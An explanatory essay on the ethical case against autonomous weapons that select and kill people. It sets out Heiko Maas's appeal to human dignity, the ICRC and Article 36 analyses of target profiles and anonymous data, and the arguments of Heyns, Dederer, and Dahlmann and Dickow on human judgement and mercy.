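# Ethical objections to autonomous weapons that decide life and death: human dignity, the German constitution and meaningful human control

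## What is the objection, and what kind of weapon is it about?

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Opponents often call such weapons killer robots. Some fear that they will malfunction or hit the wrong people. Others think that a machine should not kill a person even when it works as intended. Heiko Maas, then the German foreign minister, briefly stated this second, ethical objection in Berlin on 15 March 2019 and linked it to his country's constitution.

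Maas was opening an arms control conference attended by around 450 experts, politicians and diplomats, according to the German broadcaster DW. He began with Fritz Haber, the German chemist whose work on ammonia made artificial fertiliser possible and who also helped the German army use poison gas in the First World War. States banned gas weapons in 1925, after tens of thousands of soldiers had died. Maas wanted states to agree on rules sooner this time, and he listed autonomous weapons first, ahead of missiles, cyberattacks and biotechnology.

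In the official English text of *Speech by Federal Foreign Minister Heiko Maas*, Maas (2019) warned of killer robots that "lord over life and death", relying only on "anonymous datasets", and are "entirely beyond human control". He said such weapons attack "humanity itself", human dignity and "the heart of our constitution".

English-language news reports used a different translation. In the Cyprus Mail's *World must keep lethal weapons under human control, Germany says* (2019), as in the DW report, the robots "make life-or-death decisions". The two translations describe slightly different wrongs. Lording over someone means standing above them as a master, which already sounds like an injury to their dignity. Making a decision is more neutral, and the natural complaint is that the wrong party is making it. Neither report quoted the sentence about dignity and the constitution, so readers got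 a warning about losing control of technology but little of the moral argument behind it.

Taken apart, the passage contains four claims:

1. A machine decides who lives and who dies.
2. It decides from anonymous data.
3. No human being controls it.
4. All this offends against humanity, human dignity and the German constitution.

The first three claims describe a weapon, and anyone can check them against real machines, though whether a machine "decides" anything depends partly on what the word means. The fourth is a moral judgement. A weapon can also fit some of the descriptions but not others. A drone that hunted one named person by face recognition would kill without human control, but its data would not be anonymous. An officer who approves one software-generated target after another keeps formal control, while the selection still rests on data. Anyone who shares Maas's conclusion has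 to say which feature justifies it, or whether all three are needed.

The fourth claim also needs dividing. "Humanity" can mean humankind or humane conduct, and a weapon can violate standards of humane conduct without endangering humankind. Dignity belongs to each person, so the victim of that wrong is the individual who dies. Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, declares human dignity inviolable in its first article, but it does not bind an American or Russian general. The constitutional claim, if sound, therefore gives only Germany a reason to avoid such weapons, while the claim about dignity, if sound, gives everyone a reason.

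Maas separated these ethical claims from the security risks. He said that fully autonomous weapons are open to manipulation and miscalculation, and he thought arms races and "flash wars", meaning conflicts that escalate automatically, were virtually inevitable. Engineers and diplomats could in principle reduce all of these risks, but that would not answer the ethical objection, because a weapon that nobody could hack and that never misread its sensors would still hold power over life and death. Nor would proving that flash wars won't happen refute the argument about dignity.

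A year later, Maas (2020) repeated the objection more briefly in *Video message by Federal Foreign Minister Heiko Maas to the Berlin Forum*, addressed to a virtual meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. He said that letting machines decide over human life and death runs against all ethical standards and "undermines human dignity itself", and he called it a red line. He no longer mentioned anonymous data or the constitution. The objection is harder to answer in this form, because better data would not resolve it. But it is also easier to challenge, because its defenders have to show what is wrong with a machine's decision as such.

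The objection was still being raised in August 2026, when the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", which they identified as "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" (Al-Monitor, 2026). The Cyprus Mail report cited an Ipsos survey from around the time of Maas's speech in which 61 percent of respondents in 26 countries opposed lethal autonomous weapons. That figure doesn't show whether respondents were concerned about dignity or about malfunctions.

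### Which weapons count

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, defines autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A person activates the weapon, and information from its surroundings then triggers the use of force. Its sensors may measure heat, movement, shape, weight or radio signals. The weapon strikes when the readings match a target profile, the set of sensor features that it treats as marking a target, such as the infrared signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore "cannot determine in advance who or what will be struck", or exactly when and where.

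A weapon can meet this definition whether it uses artificial intelligence or is quite crude. A missile that steers itself does not count if a person has already chosen its target, because the definition concerns only autonomy in selecting and attacking targets. It also excludes decision-support systems, which propose targets to people who then decide whether to attack. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists these systems separately.

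The United States uses nearly the same definition, and so do many campaigners against these weapons. The philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) call it the standard view in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* and criticise it as too broad, because it covers missile interceptors, anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radar emissions) and even landmines, all of which have existed for decades. They find that some critics of autonomous weapons implicitly have something much narrower and more sophisticated in mind. Governments can also exploit a narrow definition. Britain's defence ministry once used "autonomous" only for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction", so it could declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans to build any.

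Lundgren and Wood want a definition that does not settle the argument in advance. If an autonomous weapon were defined as one that rewrites its own program in the field, such weapons would be almost impossible to test, and the definition itself would decide the case against them. Maas's phrase "entirely beyond human control" has a little of this problem, because most people would condemn any weapon that fits it. The standard definition is therefore a better starting point, even though it covers much that never worried Maas.

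In September 2026 government experts in Geneva agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons that, as Lundgren and Wood note, largely follows the American one. There was still no legally binding definition as of early November 2026, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper on human control that the German parliament's research service prepared for one of its members.

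### From finding a target to attacking it

The same paper breaks an attack down into searching, detecting, selecting, tracking and engaging. For example, the radar of a gun that defends a warship sweeps the sky (searching) and picks up an object (detecting). A computer compares the object's speed and course with a target profile and classes it as an incoming missile to be shot down (selecting). The gun follows the object (tracking) and fires (engaging). Machines have long done the searching and tracking without much moral alarm. The dispute is about selecting and engaging, and about the human's role in those two steps.

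Some weapons require a person to approve each attack. Remotely piloted armed drones are a familiar example. The aircraft may hold its own course, but a person looks at the camera image, picks the target and releases the missile. Military writers call this having a human "in the loop". Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon system under the ICRC's definition.

Other weapons attack unless a person stops them, an arrangement known as having a human "on the loop". The warship's gun is one example. Navies have used these close-in weapon systems, such as the American Phalanx, since the 1970s, because an incoming missile leaves too little time for anyone to authorise each burst. An operator watches and can cancel or suspend the attack. Both the ICRC and the Pentagon count these guns as autonomous despite the supervision. It is debatable how much control a veto gives when the operator has only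 seconds to use it, and the answer affects what could count as "meaningful" human control.

Nobody can intervene when an anti-personnel landmine goes off. The weight of a foot sets it off, and the soldier who buried it may have gone home years ago. The ICRC describes mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons.

Maas's objection applies to fewer weapons than the definition does. Phalanx selects and engages targets, but it violates nobody's dignity when it destroys a missile. His words fit weapons that attack people without human supervision. The ICRC makes a similar distinction. It wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose behaviour users cannot predict, and to restrict the rest.

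Landmines are a difficult case for the objection. A mine kills people on the basis of a single crude measurement, with no one in control, so it fits Maas's description fairly well. Yet the ICRC attributes the ban that many states have placed on anti-personnel mines to their indiscriminate effects, which have nothing to do with who or what decides. A defender of the objection can answer that mines were wrong for both reasons and that people noticed the more visible one first. A critic will say that a mine doesn't decide anything but simply goes off, and that a drone with better sensors may be doing the same in a more complicated way. If the critic is right, the first of Maas's four claims is a figure of speech, and the people who built and launched the weapon made whatever decision there was.

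It is hard to establish how far real weapons have moved towards the kind Maas feared. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and that an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. It also sees those limits loosening. In June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told *New Scientist* that drones with no human oversight had killed soldiers on the battlefield two years earlier, but this remains unproven.

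### The rules that already apply

International humanitarian law, which governs how armed conflicts are fought, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all others. Three of its rules come up constantly in this debate. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, to attack only combatants and military objectives, and to spare combatants who are wounded or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precautions are the practical steps attackers must take to limit civilian harm, such as verifying the target, choosing a suitable weapon and calling off the strike if the situation changes.

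The Bundestag's researchers conclude that autonomous weapons do not violate international law as such. They see the difficulty in judgements that someone has to make on the spot, and they record supporters' reply that they expect the weapons to bring more precision, more speed and fewer human errors. The ICRC is stricter and holds that all three rules presuppose human judgement about the particular situation. Because the user of an autonomous weapon does not know which target it will strike, a commander has to assess beforehand every strike it might carry out, across the whole area and time in which it is active. The ICRC considers this possible only under tight limits. It is especially difficult when the targets are people, since a soldier can surrender or be wounded after the weapon is activated but before it strikes.

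Maas's objection is separate from these three rules. Humanitarian law permits the killing of enemy combatants, so a weapon that killed only combatants, and stopped whenever one of them surrendered, could satisfy all three. Maas would still call it an attack on human dignity. The ICRC also separates the ethical concerns from the legal ones. In its legal paper, it sets the ethical concerns aside as something states must address in addition to meeting the legal requirements.

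States have argued about both the objection and the kind of weapon it concerns mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 United Nations treaty that bans or restricts excessively injurious or indiscriminate weapons. Its 128 member states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a result. The Lausanne law professor Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty at their conference in November 2026. They settled for further talks after the United States and Russia resisted, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

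### What has to be settled first

Whether the objection succeeds depends on what it means to select a person from data, and on whether a pilot who fires at a shape on a screen does anything better. It also depends on whether death by machine wrongs the victim in a way that death by artillery shell does not. If it does, the next question is whether that wrong would outweigh the civilian lives saved if machines turned out to kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. German law adds the question of whether a weapon that kills a soldier because he matches a target profile makes him a mere object of state action, which is the test German courts apply to violations of dignity.

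As a remedy, Maas proposed an international principle of effective human control over all lethal weapons. Lawyers disagree about whether existing law already requires such control, and how much of it. Control addresses the complaint that nobody is in charge, but it might not be enough, because an officer who approves a strike may know nothing about the person on the screen beyond the machine's anonymous data.

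## What does it mean to select a person to be killed from anonymous data?

A weapon that selects people from data has no access to who they are, only sensor readings to compare with its target profile. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper by Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises new weapons, contrasts this with the traditional use of guns and bombs. An artillery crew applies force to a "where and when", firing at a spot where someone has decided the enemy is. An autonomous weapon applies force to a "what", and its user leaves the exact time and place to the sensors.

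### From sensor reading to attack

When a small drone searches a strip of land for enemy soldiers, its camera produces a grid of numbers, each recording the brightness or heat at one point of the scene. Nothing in the machine represents a person yet.

Software then extracts features from the grid, such as edges, outlines and how a patch moves between frames. Engineers used to choose these features by hand. With machine learning, the software derives them from thousands of labelled pictures, and the engineers may be unable to tell which ones determined the result.

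The weapon then compares its sensor data with the target profile. A profile for "enemy soldier" might combine an upright human outline, a long object at chest height and a helmet of a certain shape. None of these features makes anyone a lawful target. They are proxies that a camera can detect and that soldiers often have, but hunters also carry long objects, and war reporters wear helmets.

The comparison yields a confidence score, say 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score measures how well the image fits what the software learned from its training pictures. It does not mean there is an 87 percent chance that the person is a soldier, because that chance also depends on who else is in the area.

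Finally, someone has to set a threshold for the score. The drone attacks if the score passes that threshold and the drone is within its permitted area and time. With a lower threshold, it attacks more soldiers but also more bystanders. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore deciding how much risk to civilians is acceptable for each soldier hit, usually well before the attack and without knowing who will be there.

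Even a simple landmine, triggered by a spring, applies a target profile. In Article 36's example, an anti-personnel mine explodes under anything that presses on it with more than 10 kilograms, while an anti-vehicle mine needs more than 150. The designers intended the anti-personnel mine for soldiers, but a child or a goat will also set it off. Every target profile has this gap between what its designers intended and what it matches. Machine learning can make the gap harder to predict, because things that look nothing like the target to a human can trigger a learned profile.

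The data used to select a person doesn't include their name, history, reason for being there or intention. Intention matters legally. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to shoulder it and fire can look similar in sensor data, although the law protects only the first. Engineers also have no agreed sign of surrender to encode. France and Belgium regard a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to talk. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently or move towards the enemy for help.

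Engineers could add profiles of what to spare, so that a weapon holds its fire when it detects an ambulance. Article 36 objects that this reverses the legal presumption. Attackers must presume that people are civilians unless there is evidence to the contrary, whereas a weapon with such profiles would spare only those who show a recognised sign. This is a good reason not to rely on the profiles, but a weaker reason to leave them out, since as an extra safeguard they would presumably save some lives.

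### How many of the people flagged are fighters?

Suppose there are 10,000 people in an area, of whom 200 are fighters and the rest are civilians. A system correctly flags 95 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 2 percent of the civilians. (These figures are invented.) It flags 190 fighters and 196 civilians, so just over half of the 386 people who match the profile are civilians.

This happens because civilians outnumber fighters by 49 to 1, so that a small error rate among civilians produces as many people as a high success rate among fighters. If *p* is the share of fighters in the population, *s* the share of fighters the system recognises and *f* the share of civilians it wrongly flags, then the share of fighters among those flagged is

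*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

which here is 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.0196), or about 49 percent. The next table keeps the same system and the same 10,000 people and changes only the number of fighters.

| Fighters among 10,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 16% |
| 200 | 190 | 196 | 51% |
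| 100 | 95 | 198 | 68% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 200 | 95% |

The same machine could be fairly discriminating along a trench line and disastrous in a town. A commander can therefore learn very little from a manufacturer's accuracy figure without knowing who is in the area.

A stricter threshold would flag fewer civilians but miss more fighters. If the system recognised only 80 percent of fighters but wrongly flagged just 0.5 percent of civilians, it would flag 160 fighters and 49 civilians in the original example, so 23 percent of those flagged would be civilians. To reduce that share to 5 percent while still recognising 95 percent of fighters, the system could wrongly flag only about one in a thousand civilians.

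If the system checked each person ten times and its errors were independent, it would flag about 1,800 of the 9,800 civilians at least once. Real errors are not independent, since a farmer with a long-handled spade may set it off every time while his neighbour never does. The true number would therefore probably be lower, but it would still tend to grow with more checks. The example also overstates the system's accuracy by counting all 190 fighters as correct, although some of them may be wounded or trying to surrender.

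Armies can change the odds by clearing civilians out of the area, much as they fence minefields. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) calls this a work-around and warns that people who remain in the zone may then have to prove they are not targets, when the burden of proof should be on the attacker. These errors are reasons to distrust such weapons in populated places. They don't show that selecting people from anonymous data is wrong, because the same arithmetic applies to a human sentry who mistakes 2 percent of civilians for fighters.

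### Three practices that "anonymous data" can describe

Maas's phrase "anonymous datasets" fits a sensor-matching weapon well, because such a weapon holds no names and needs none. But it also fits a practice in which people do the selecting. In an abstract reproduced in Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller defines signature strikes as drone attacks on groups of men who show characteristics associated with terrorist activity but whose identities are unknown. He writes that they made up the vast majority of American drone attacks. Of 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010, according to a Reuters report he cites, only 8 percent were senior figures of the sort whose identities might have been known. Heller contrasts these attacks, in a lecture reported by UCLA, with "personality" strikes on known individuals,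 such as the one that killed the American-born Anwar al-Awlaki in Yemen in 2011. (American drone strikes in Yemen also led to the Ramstein case in the German courts.)

Critics of signature strikes make two complaints that Article 36 extends to autonomous weapons. The first is that the signatures don't match the legal categories, since carrying a gun, for example, does not make someone a member of an armed group. The second is that even where a signature would justify an attack, there may be little evidence that a particular person fits it. The categories can also become very crude. Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes* (2012) quotes a New York Times report that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. The administration used this method to count the dead, and Article 36 asks what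 would stop officials from using the same categories to choose targets.

American attacks on boats accused of smuggling drugs rest on a similar inference. In one case, DW reported, the military justified a strike by saying that the boat carried narcotics and was on a known trafficking route. Officials admitted to lawmakers that they did not know the identities of the people they were killing, according to The Intercept (2025). The campaign had killed 227 people by September 2026 (Turse, 2026, *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes*), and a strike on 30 November killed six more (Ceder, 2026, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*). Human officers order these strikes, yet the victims are about as anonymous as anyone a killer robot might select, so putting people in charge does not by itself end anonymous killing.

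Some software instead scores identified individuals. The best-known example is Israel's Lavender system, which reportedly rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Such software needs a lot of data about particular people, so Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* argues that people have a right to refuse the use of their personal data in military systems. The data may be wrong or the inference bad, but the data are not anonymous. The victim would complain that the attackers had a file on him and still did not know him, which is almost the opposite of Maas's complaint.

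### What is in use in late 2026

Air defence is the most established use of autonomous selection, and its targets are mainly incoming missiles, shells and aircraft. Anja Dahlmann and Marcel Dickow, researchers at a Berlin foreign policy institute, explain in *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that these systems work in simple and clearly structured environments. Very little else in the sky resembles a missile heading for a ship, so the problem of telling combatants from civilians hardly arises.

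Loitering munitions are drones with a warhead that circle an area until there is something to attack. The ICRC counts some of them as autonomous weapons. Israel's Harpy, for example, searches for radar signals and dives on their source. An operator normally assigns the target for Russia's Lancet, which then guides itself in the final dive. Both were built mainly to destroy equipment, but they may also kill people operating a radar or sitting in a vehicle.

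In Ukraine, jamming has pushed both armies towards drones that can finish an attack without a radio link. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* describes a Ukrainian module, TFL-1, that steers small camera-guided drones over the last 400 to 500 metres and can hit people as well as equipment. Such guidance spread to short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and to mid-range drones in 2026, according to Trench Art. Software on long-range drones also identifies military equipment by analysing live video near the end of the flight, according to Ukraine's defence ministry in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026).

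If a pilot marks a soldier before the link to the drone breaks, a human has selected him, so the drone does not count as an autonomous weapon. But nobody can then call off the attack. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres, which is long enough for the soldier to see it and raise his hands in surrender.

There is much less evidence of drones that select people entirely by themselves. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reports in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that AI in Ukraine performs specific tasks, such as recognising or tracking targets, but typically not the whole sequence of finding, selecting and attacking. A drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard similarly spoke of "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but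 Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

The main reported exception is a test that became public in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes how ten drones in what their developers called "Terminator mode" reportedly cut their radio links near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, searched for targets and attacked them. The source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, who says in Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication* that "everything that it finds in that particular area will be dead". Operators later sent other drones to look at the results, which he describes as "a couple of soldiers and one truck".

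Kokhanovskyy was not there, and Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Ukraine officially bans fully autonomous targeting of humans in the final stage of an attack, though officials were discussing looser rules with defence companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. If Kokhanovskyy's description is right, the drones may not have distinguished soldiers from civilians at all. The targeting would have depended on where they were sent, a stretch of front where soldiers presumably made up more than half of the people present, the share in the top row of the table.

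Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia has drones that navigate without satellites, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. They run on cheap single-board computers, one of which costs about $100, so cost is unlikely to keep such weapons rare. On 2 December 2026 Russian forces attacked Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance. Autonomous guidance may mean only that a drone navigates by itself, so the attack doesn't establish that the drones chose their own targets.

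### Is anonymity itself a wrong?

Soldiers have always killed people they did not know. The law lets them attack enemy combatants because of their status, whether or not those combatants volunteered or have ever fired a rifle. Uniforms exist partly so that strangers can recognise one another as enemies, and in that sense a uniform is a target profile for human eyes. Artillery is even more anonymous, because the crew may never see anyone, while a drone's camera at least detects that something is there. If anonymity wronged the victim, most killing in modern war would have been wrong for that reason long before autonomous weapons existed, a conclusion that a pacifist could accept but a foreign minister whose country has an army hardly could.

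Selecting a person by his identity is not obviously better, because killing a man for who he is resembles an assassination. The impersonal character of war gives a soldier some protection, since an enemy who attacks him only as a soldier has nothing against him personally and has to stop once the soldier surrenders.

Defenders of the objection can reply that a human attacker who looks at the target may still notice the individual. Article 36 stresses that people who decide on an attack can choose not to carry it out even when someone fits the description of a valid target. George Orwell recalled that in the Spanish Civil War he held his fire when an enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target and was not surrendering, so an army would be unlikely to write a profile that spared him.

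Machines with human operators can leave room for surrender, as long as someone is watching when a soldier raises his hands. President Zelenskyy said in 2026 that Russian soldiers had surrendered to a Ukrainian force made up only of drones and ground robots, as reported in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. In a comparable operation in December 2024, people steered the ground robots by remote control.

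Being able to see people does not guarantee that an attacker will spare them, however. After an American strike on a boat in September 2025, the attackers could see two survivors, who climbed onto the wreckage, shirtless, and at one point waved. Admiral Frank Bradley ordered a second strike because he believed there was still cocaine in the hull, according to a person familiar with his briefing to lawmakers quoted in 1News' *What to know as lawmakers disclose vivid new details* (2025).

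The reply works, but it applies to fewer cases than its defenders might want. An autonomous weapon takes away a chance of mercy when it replaces a soldier who would have looked at the target, but little or none when it replaces an artillery barrage. Anonymity becomes a serious fault when it hides something that ought to stop the attack, such as a surrender. The fault then lies in the attacker's failure to find this out and has little to do with not knowing the victim's name.

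Campaigners against autonomous weapons usually phrase the complaint as an objection to "digital dehumanisation". Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* defines this as reducing people to data and then using the data to make decisions, or take actions, that harm them. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, was using the term by 2021. Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* (2023) describes it as a central theme of the coalition's conference in Costa Rica in early 2023. Campaigners see autonomous weapons as being at the severe end of a range of automated decisions about people.

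The definition is broad enough to cover a computer that wrongly refuses someone a loan. It also covers software that scores named individuals, which suggests that the campaigners object to reducing people to data rather than to anonymity. More data would not answer that objection, because a weapon that matched a face, a name and ten years of phone records would still be working from data. But a critic would want the campaign to prove its claim that the process "deprives people of dignity", since a human drone operator may also have only a pale shape on an infrared screen to judge by.

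According to Article 36, an operator can understand the shape as a human being, whereas the weapon "simply attacks the source of certain patterns of sensor data". The organisation applies this argument only to target profiles meant to identify people, not to every weapon that harms them. A weapon that recognises tanks kills their crews, but nobody has encoded the crew as the target. This gives treaty negotiators a workable distinction, though tank crews may find it unconvincing.

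Dahlmann and Dickow also argue that robots do not understand what it means to kill a human being, and so the person selected becomes "a data point, that is, just an object". They add that no technical improvement can solve this. If they are right, the problem would remain even if the data were complete and the victim's name were known, because the machine would still not understand what killing a person means.

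## Does being killed by a machine violate a person's dignity?

Suppose identical missiles instantly kill two combatants from the same army, neither of whom was already wounded or trying to surrender. A pilot watched the first man on a screen, decided to attack him and fired from a drone. An autonomous drone detected the second man, matched him to its target profile and fired. Did the second man suffer a wrong that the first did not?

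In the example, the pilot and the machine are equally good at avoiding mistakes, civilian deaths and extra pain, and differ only in the manner of killing. The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines could do better than soldiers, but that is a separate question.

Human dignity is the worth that every person has simply by being a person. An attacker violates it by failing to respect that worth, though no attack can destroy it. Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that soldiers may kill enemy soldiers, so an objection based on dignity must rest on something specific to killing by machine. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2018), a report by Amoroso, Sauer and colleagues for Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation, distinguishes two possible grounds. One is the killer's duty not to take a life without considered human judgement. The other is the victim's right not to be left without any hope of changing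 his fate.

### Why opponents want an argument from dignity

Campaigners won bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions by showing that these weapons harm civilians indiscriminately, and the campaign against killer robots began with the same argument. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer share the worry about civilians but think it is the wrong basis for a ban.

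Rosert and Sauer's first reason is that a ban based on the weapons' failure to tell soldiers from civilians would lose its justification if engineers built one that could do so reliably. Opponents of a ban already make this point, and they draw its supporters into hypothetical disputes about future technology. Even without better machines, states could answer the worry by confining the weapons to places with few civilians, such as the high seas. Their second, moral reason is that an argument only about civilians implies that there is nothing wrong with letting machines kill soldiers, who also have dignity.

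Both are good reasons to want a dignity argument, but they don't show that one works. If better technology cannot weaken the argument, then the argument cannot rely on the technology's flaws. It has to show that being killed by a machine violates a person's dignity even if the weapon never hits the wrong person.

### Nobody weighs the decision

The American philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that the law of war requires a human decision behind every use of lethal force. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who was then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, took up the idea in his 2013 report to the United Nations, and Heyns (2017) developed it in a later article. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

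1. Nobody may take a human life arbitrarily, even in war.
2. A killing is arbitrary unless a human being has considered whether to take life in the case at hand.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a person, no human being has done this.
4. So the killing is arbitrary, even if the victim was a lawful target.

Heyns supports the second premise with comparisons from outside war. Courts don't let machines judge defendants, although sports officials let them judge whether a ball was out. Heyns thinks people would still refuse to be tried by a computer even if lawyers could no longer tell its rulings from a human judge's. He also compares target profiles to the mandatory death penalty. Many lawyers hold that a legislature violates the right to life when it orders death for everyone who meets certain criteria, because a judge has to look at the particular case. Whoever programs an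 autonomous weapon also decides in advance, and in the abstract, that people of a certain description will die.

A weakness of the comparison with courts is that nobody asks what an enemy soldier did and what he deserves, as a judge would ask about a defendant. The German law professor Hans-Georg Dederer, in *Letale Autonome Waffensysteme (LAWS)* (2018), points out that an attack on a combatant is based on his status, not on a moral verdict. If the attack is militarily necessary and the weapon and its use are lawful, humanitarian law requires no further moral assessment. In this respect the law of war has always resembled a mandatory sentence, and Dederer sees no reason why death should be more terrible when a machine causes it.

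But humanitarian law permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants without ordering them to. Heyns therefore argues that an attack has to pass two tests before a human soldier fires. It must be lawful, and a human being must also find it necessary and warranted in this particular case. Sometimes a soldier concludes that an attack would be "lawful, but it's awful", and holds fire. Dederer's account covers the first test. An autonomous weapon can at best apply that test, so no one applies the second.

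If the second premise requires someone to think about each individual who dies, it also rules out artillery and most other long-range weapons. Heyns requires only that deliberation take place "somewhere in the decision-making loop" and says that it need not cover every release of force.

This makes his position more reasonable, but it also permits many autonomous weapons. Suppose an officer has watched an enemy trench for a week and knows that only soldiers are there. She sends an autonomous drone to attack whoever it finds in the trench within the next three minutes. She has considered the case at least as carefully as an artillery officer would, so the third premise is false of her attack. Heyns accepts something similar for a weapon that enters a building to kill one military commander whom a human has identified. He thinks its user might well keep meaningful human control, because the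 space is confined and the strike follows soon after launch.

He objects that whoever activates a fully autonomous weapon cannot know the full circumstances when it strikes. A gunner also lacks this knowledge while his shell is in the air, but only for a minute or so. A drone that searches a valley for two days may meet people and situations that nobody foresaw at launch. The objection is therefore stronger the longer a weapon stays active and the more ground it covers.

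### The machine does not know what it is doing

Dahlmann and Dickow concentrate on what the machine lacks. Their claim that the target becomes a mere data point rests on these steps:

1. Dignity requires that nobody be made into an object.
2. Whoever decides to kill a person must therefore understand, and reflect on, the fact that they are ending another person's life.
3. A machine has no understanding of mortality or of the value of life.
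4. So when a machine decides to kill, it makes the victim an object.

In his United Nations report, Heyns put the third step this way: "Machines lack morality and mortality". He also mentions a description of such weapons as a way of exterminating people like vermin, which evokes a mechanised pesticide.

The third step is hard to dispute for today's weapons. A drone that compares outlines with a target profile does not understand that people die. An artillery shell doesn't either, but nobody objects to that, because the gunner makes the decision. Likewise, if an autonomous weapon only carries out an officer's decision, the officer is the one who must understand what killing means, and she presumably does.

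Dahlmann and Dickow's argument therefore works only if the machine takes over a decision that a human would otherwise make. That can happen even if the machine doesn't "decide" anything in the full sense. Suppose a commander has one missile and two enemy trucks in range, and tosses a coin to choose between them. Nobody has chosen the men in one truck over the men in the other, yet the toss hardly violates anyone's dignity, because the commander has already judged that either attack would be justified. Now suppose he tosses the coin to decide whether to attack at all, because he can't be bothered to think about it. This is much worse, because he has left the question of whether people should die to something that cannot consider it.

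An officer using an autonomous weapon may judge that an attack on a particular group is warranted and leave only the order of the targets to the machine, or she may let the machine determine whether, when and whom to attack. The machine's lack of understanding matters in the second case, because no human understanding takes its place.

Human soldiers don't always recognise the people they kill as persons. Some kill with indifference, and some kill with hatred and enjoy it. Heyns replies that some humans lack moral qualities but machines, by their nature, can never have them. This shows only that a human killer could have recognised the victim as a person, and a man shot by a soldier who thinks of him as vermin gains little from that unused capacity. Still, the capacity may matter even when it goes unused. Defendants are entitled to a judge who is able to weigh their case, and the laziness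 of some judges would not justify deciding cases by dice.

### The victim cannot appeal to anyone's mercy

The next argument, also from Heyns, starts from the person under attack:

1. Someone who faces a human attacker can appeal to the attacker's humanity, or at least hope that it will play a part.
2. To respect a person's dignity is to treat him as more than an object to be destroyed, and leaving room for this hope is part of that.
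3. Someone whom a machine attacks has "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy".
4. So an attack by a machine violates his dignity.

Heyns gives the example of Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came upon a badly damaged American bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross. Instead he escorted the bomber to safety, protecting it from other German planes. The crew had not surrendered, and the law did not require him to spare them.

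Stories like this one, or Orwell's about the soldier holding up his trousers, combine two points. The first is about the number of deaths. If soldiers sometimes spare people whom they could lawfully kill, then, as Heyns says, a weapon set to use all the force that the law allows will take lives that a human would have spared. Anyone who counts the lives that machines might save or take should include these deaths. The second point is the loss of the chance to appeal, and it is the only one that remains when machine and soldier kill exactly the same people.

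Mercy seems to matter for more than the chance of survival it offers. If engineers programmed a drone to spare one lawful target in every hundred at random, and human pilots relented equally often, the odds of survival would be the same. Something would still seem to be missing, because the random selection would have nothing to do with the person spared, whereas Franz Stigler, the German pilot who spared an American bomber crew in 1943, responded to what he saw. People value mercy partly because it shows that someone was open to responding to them.

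A person can have a claim to a hearing without having a claim to a particular result. A prisoner, for example, has no right to a pardon, but he could reasonably complain if the state threw away every petition unread. This comparison may help answer critics who say that removing the possibility of mercy wrongs nobody, because nobody has a right to mercy. A pilot who shoots down a crippled bomber does its crew no legal wrong and perhaps no moral one, but the crew might still have a claim to have someone consider sparing them.

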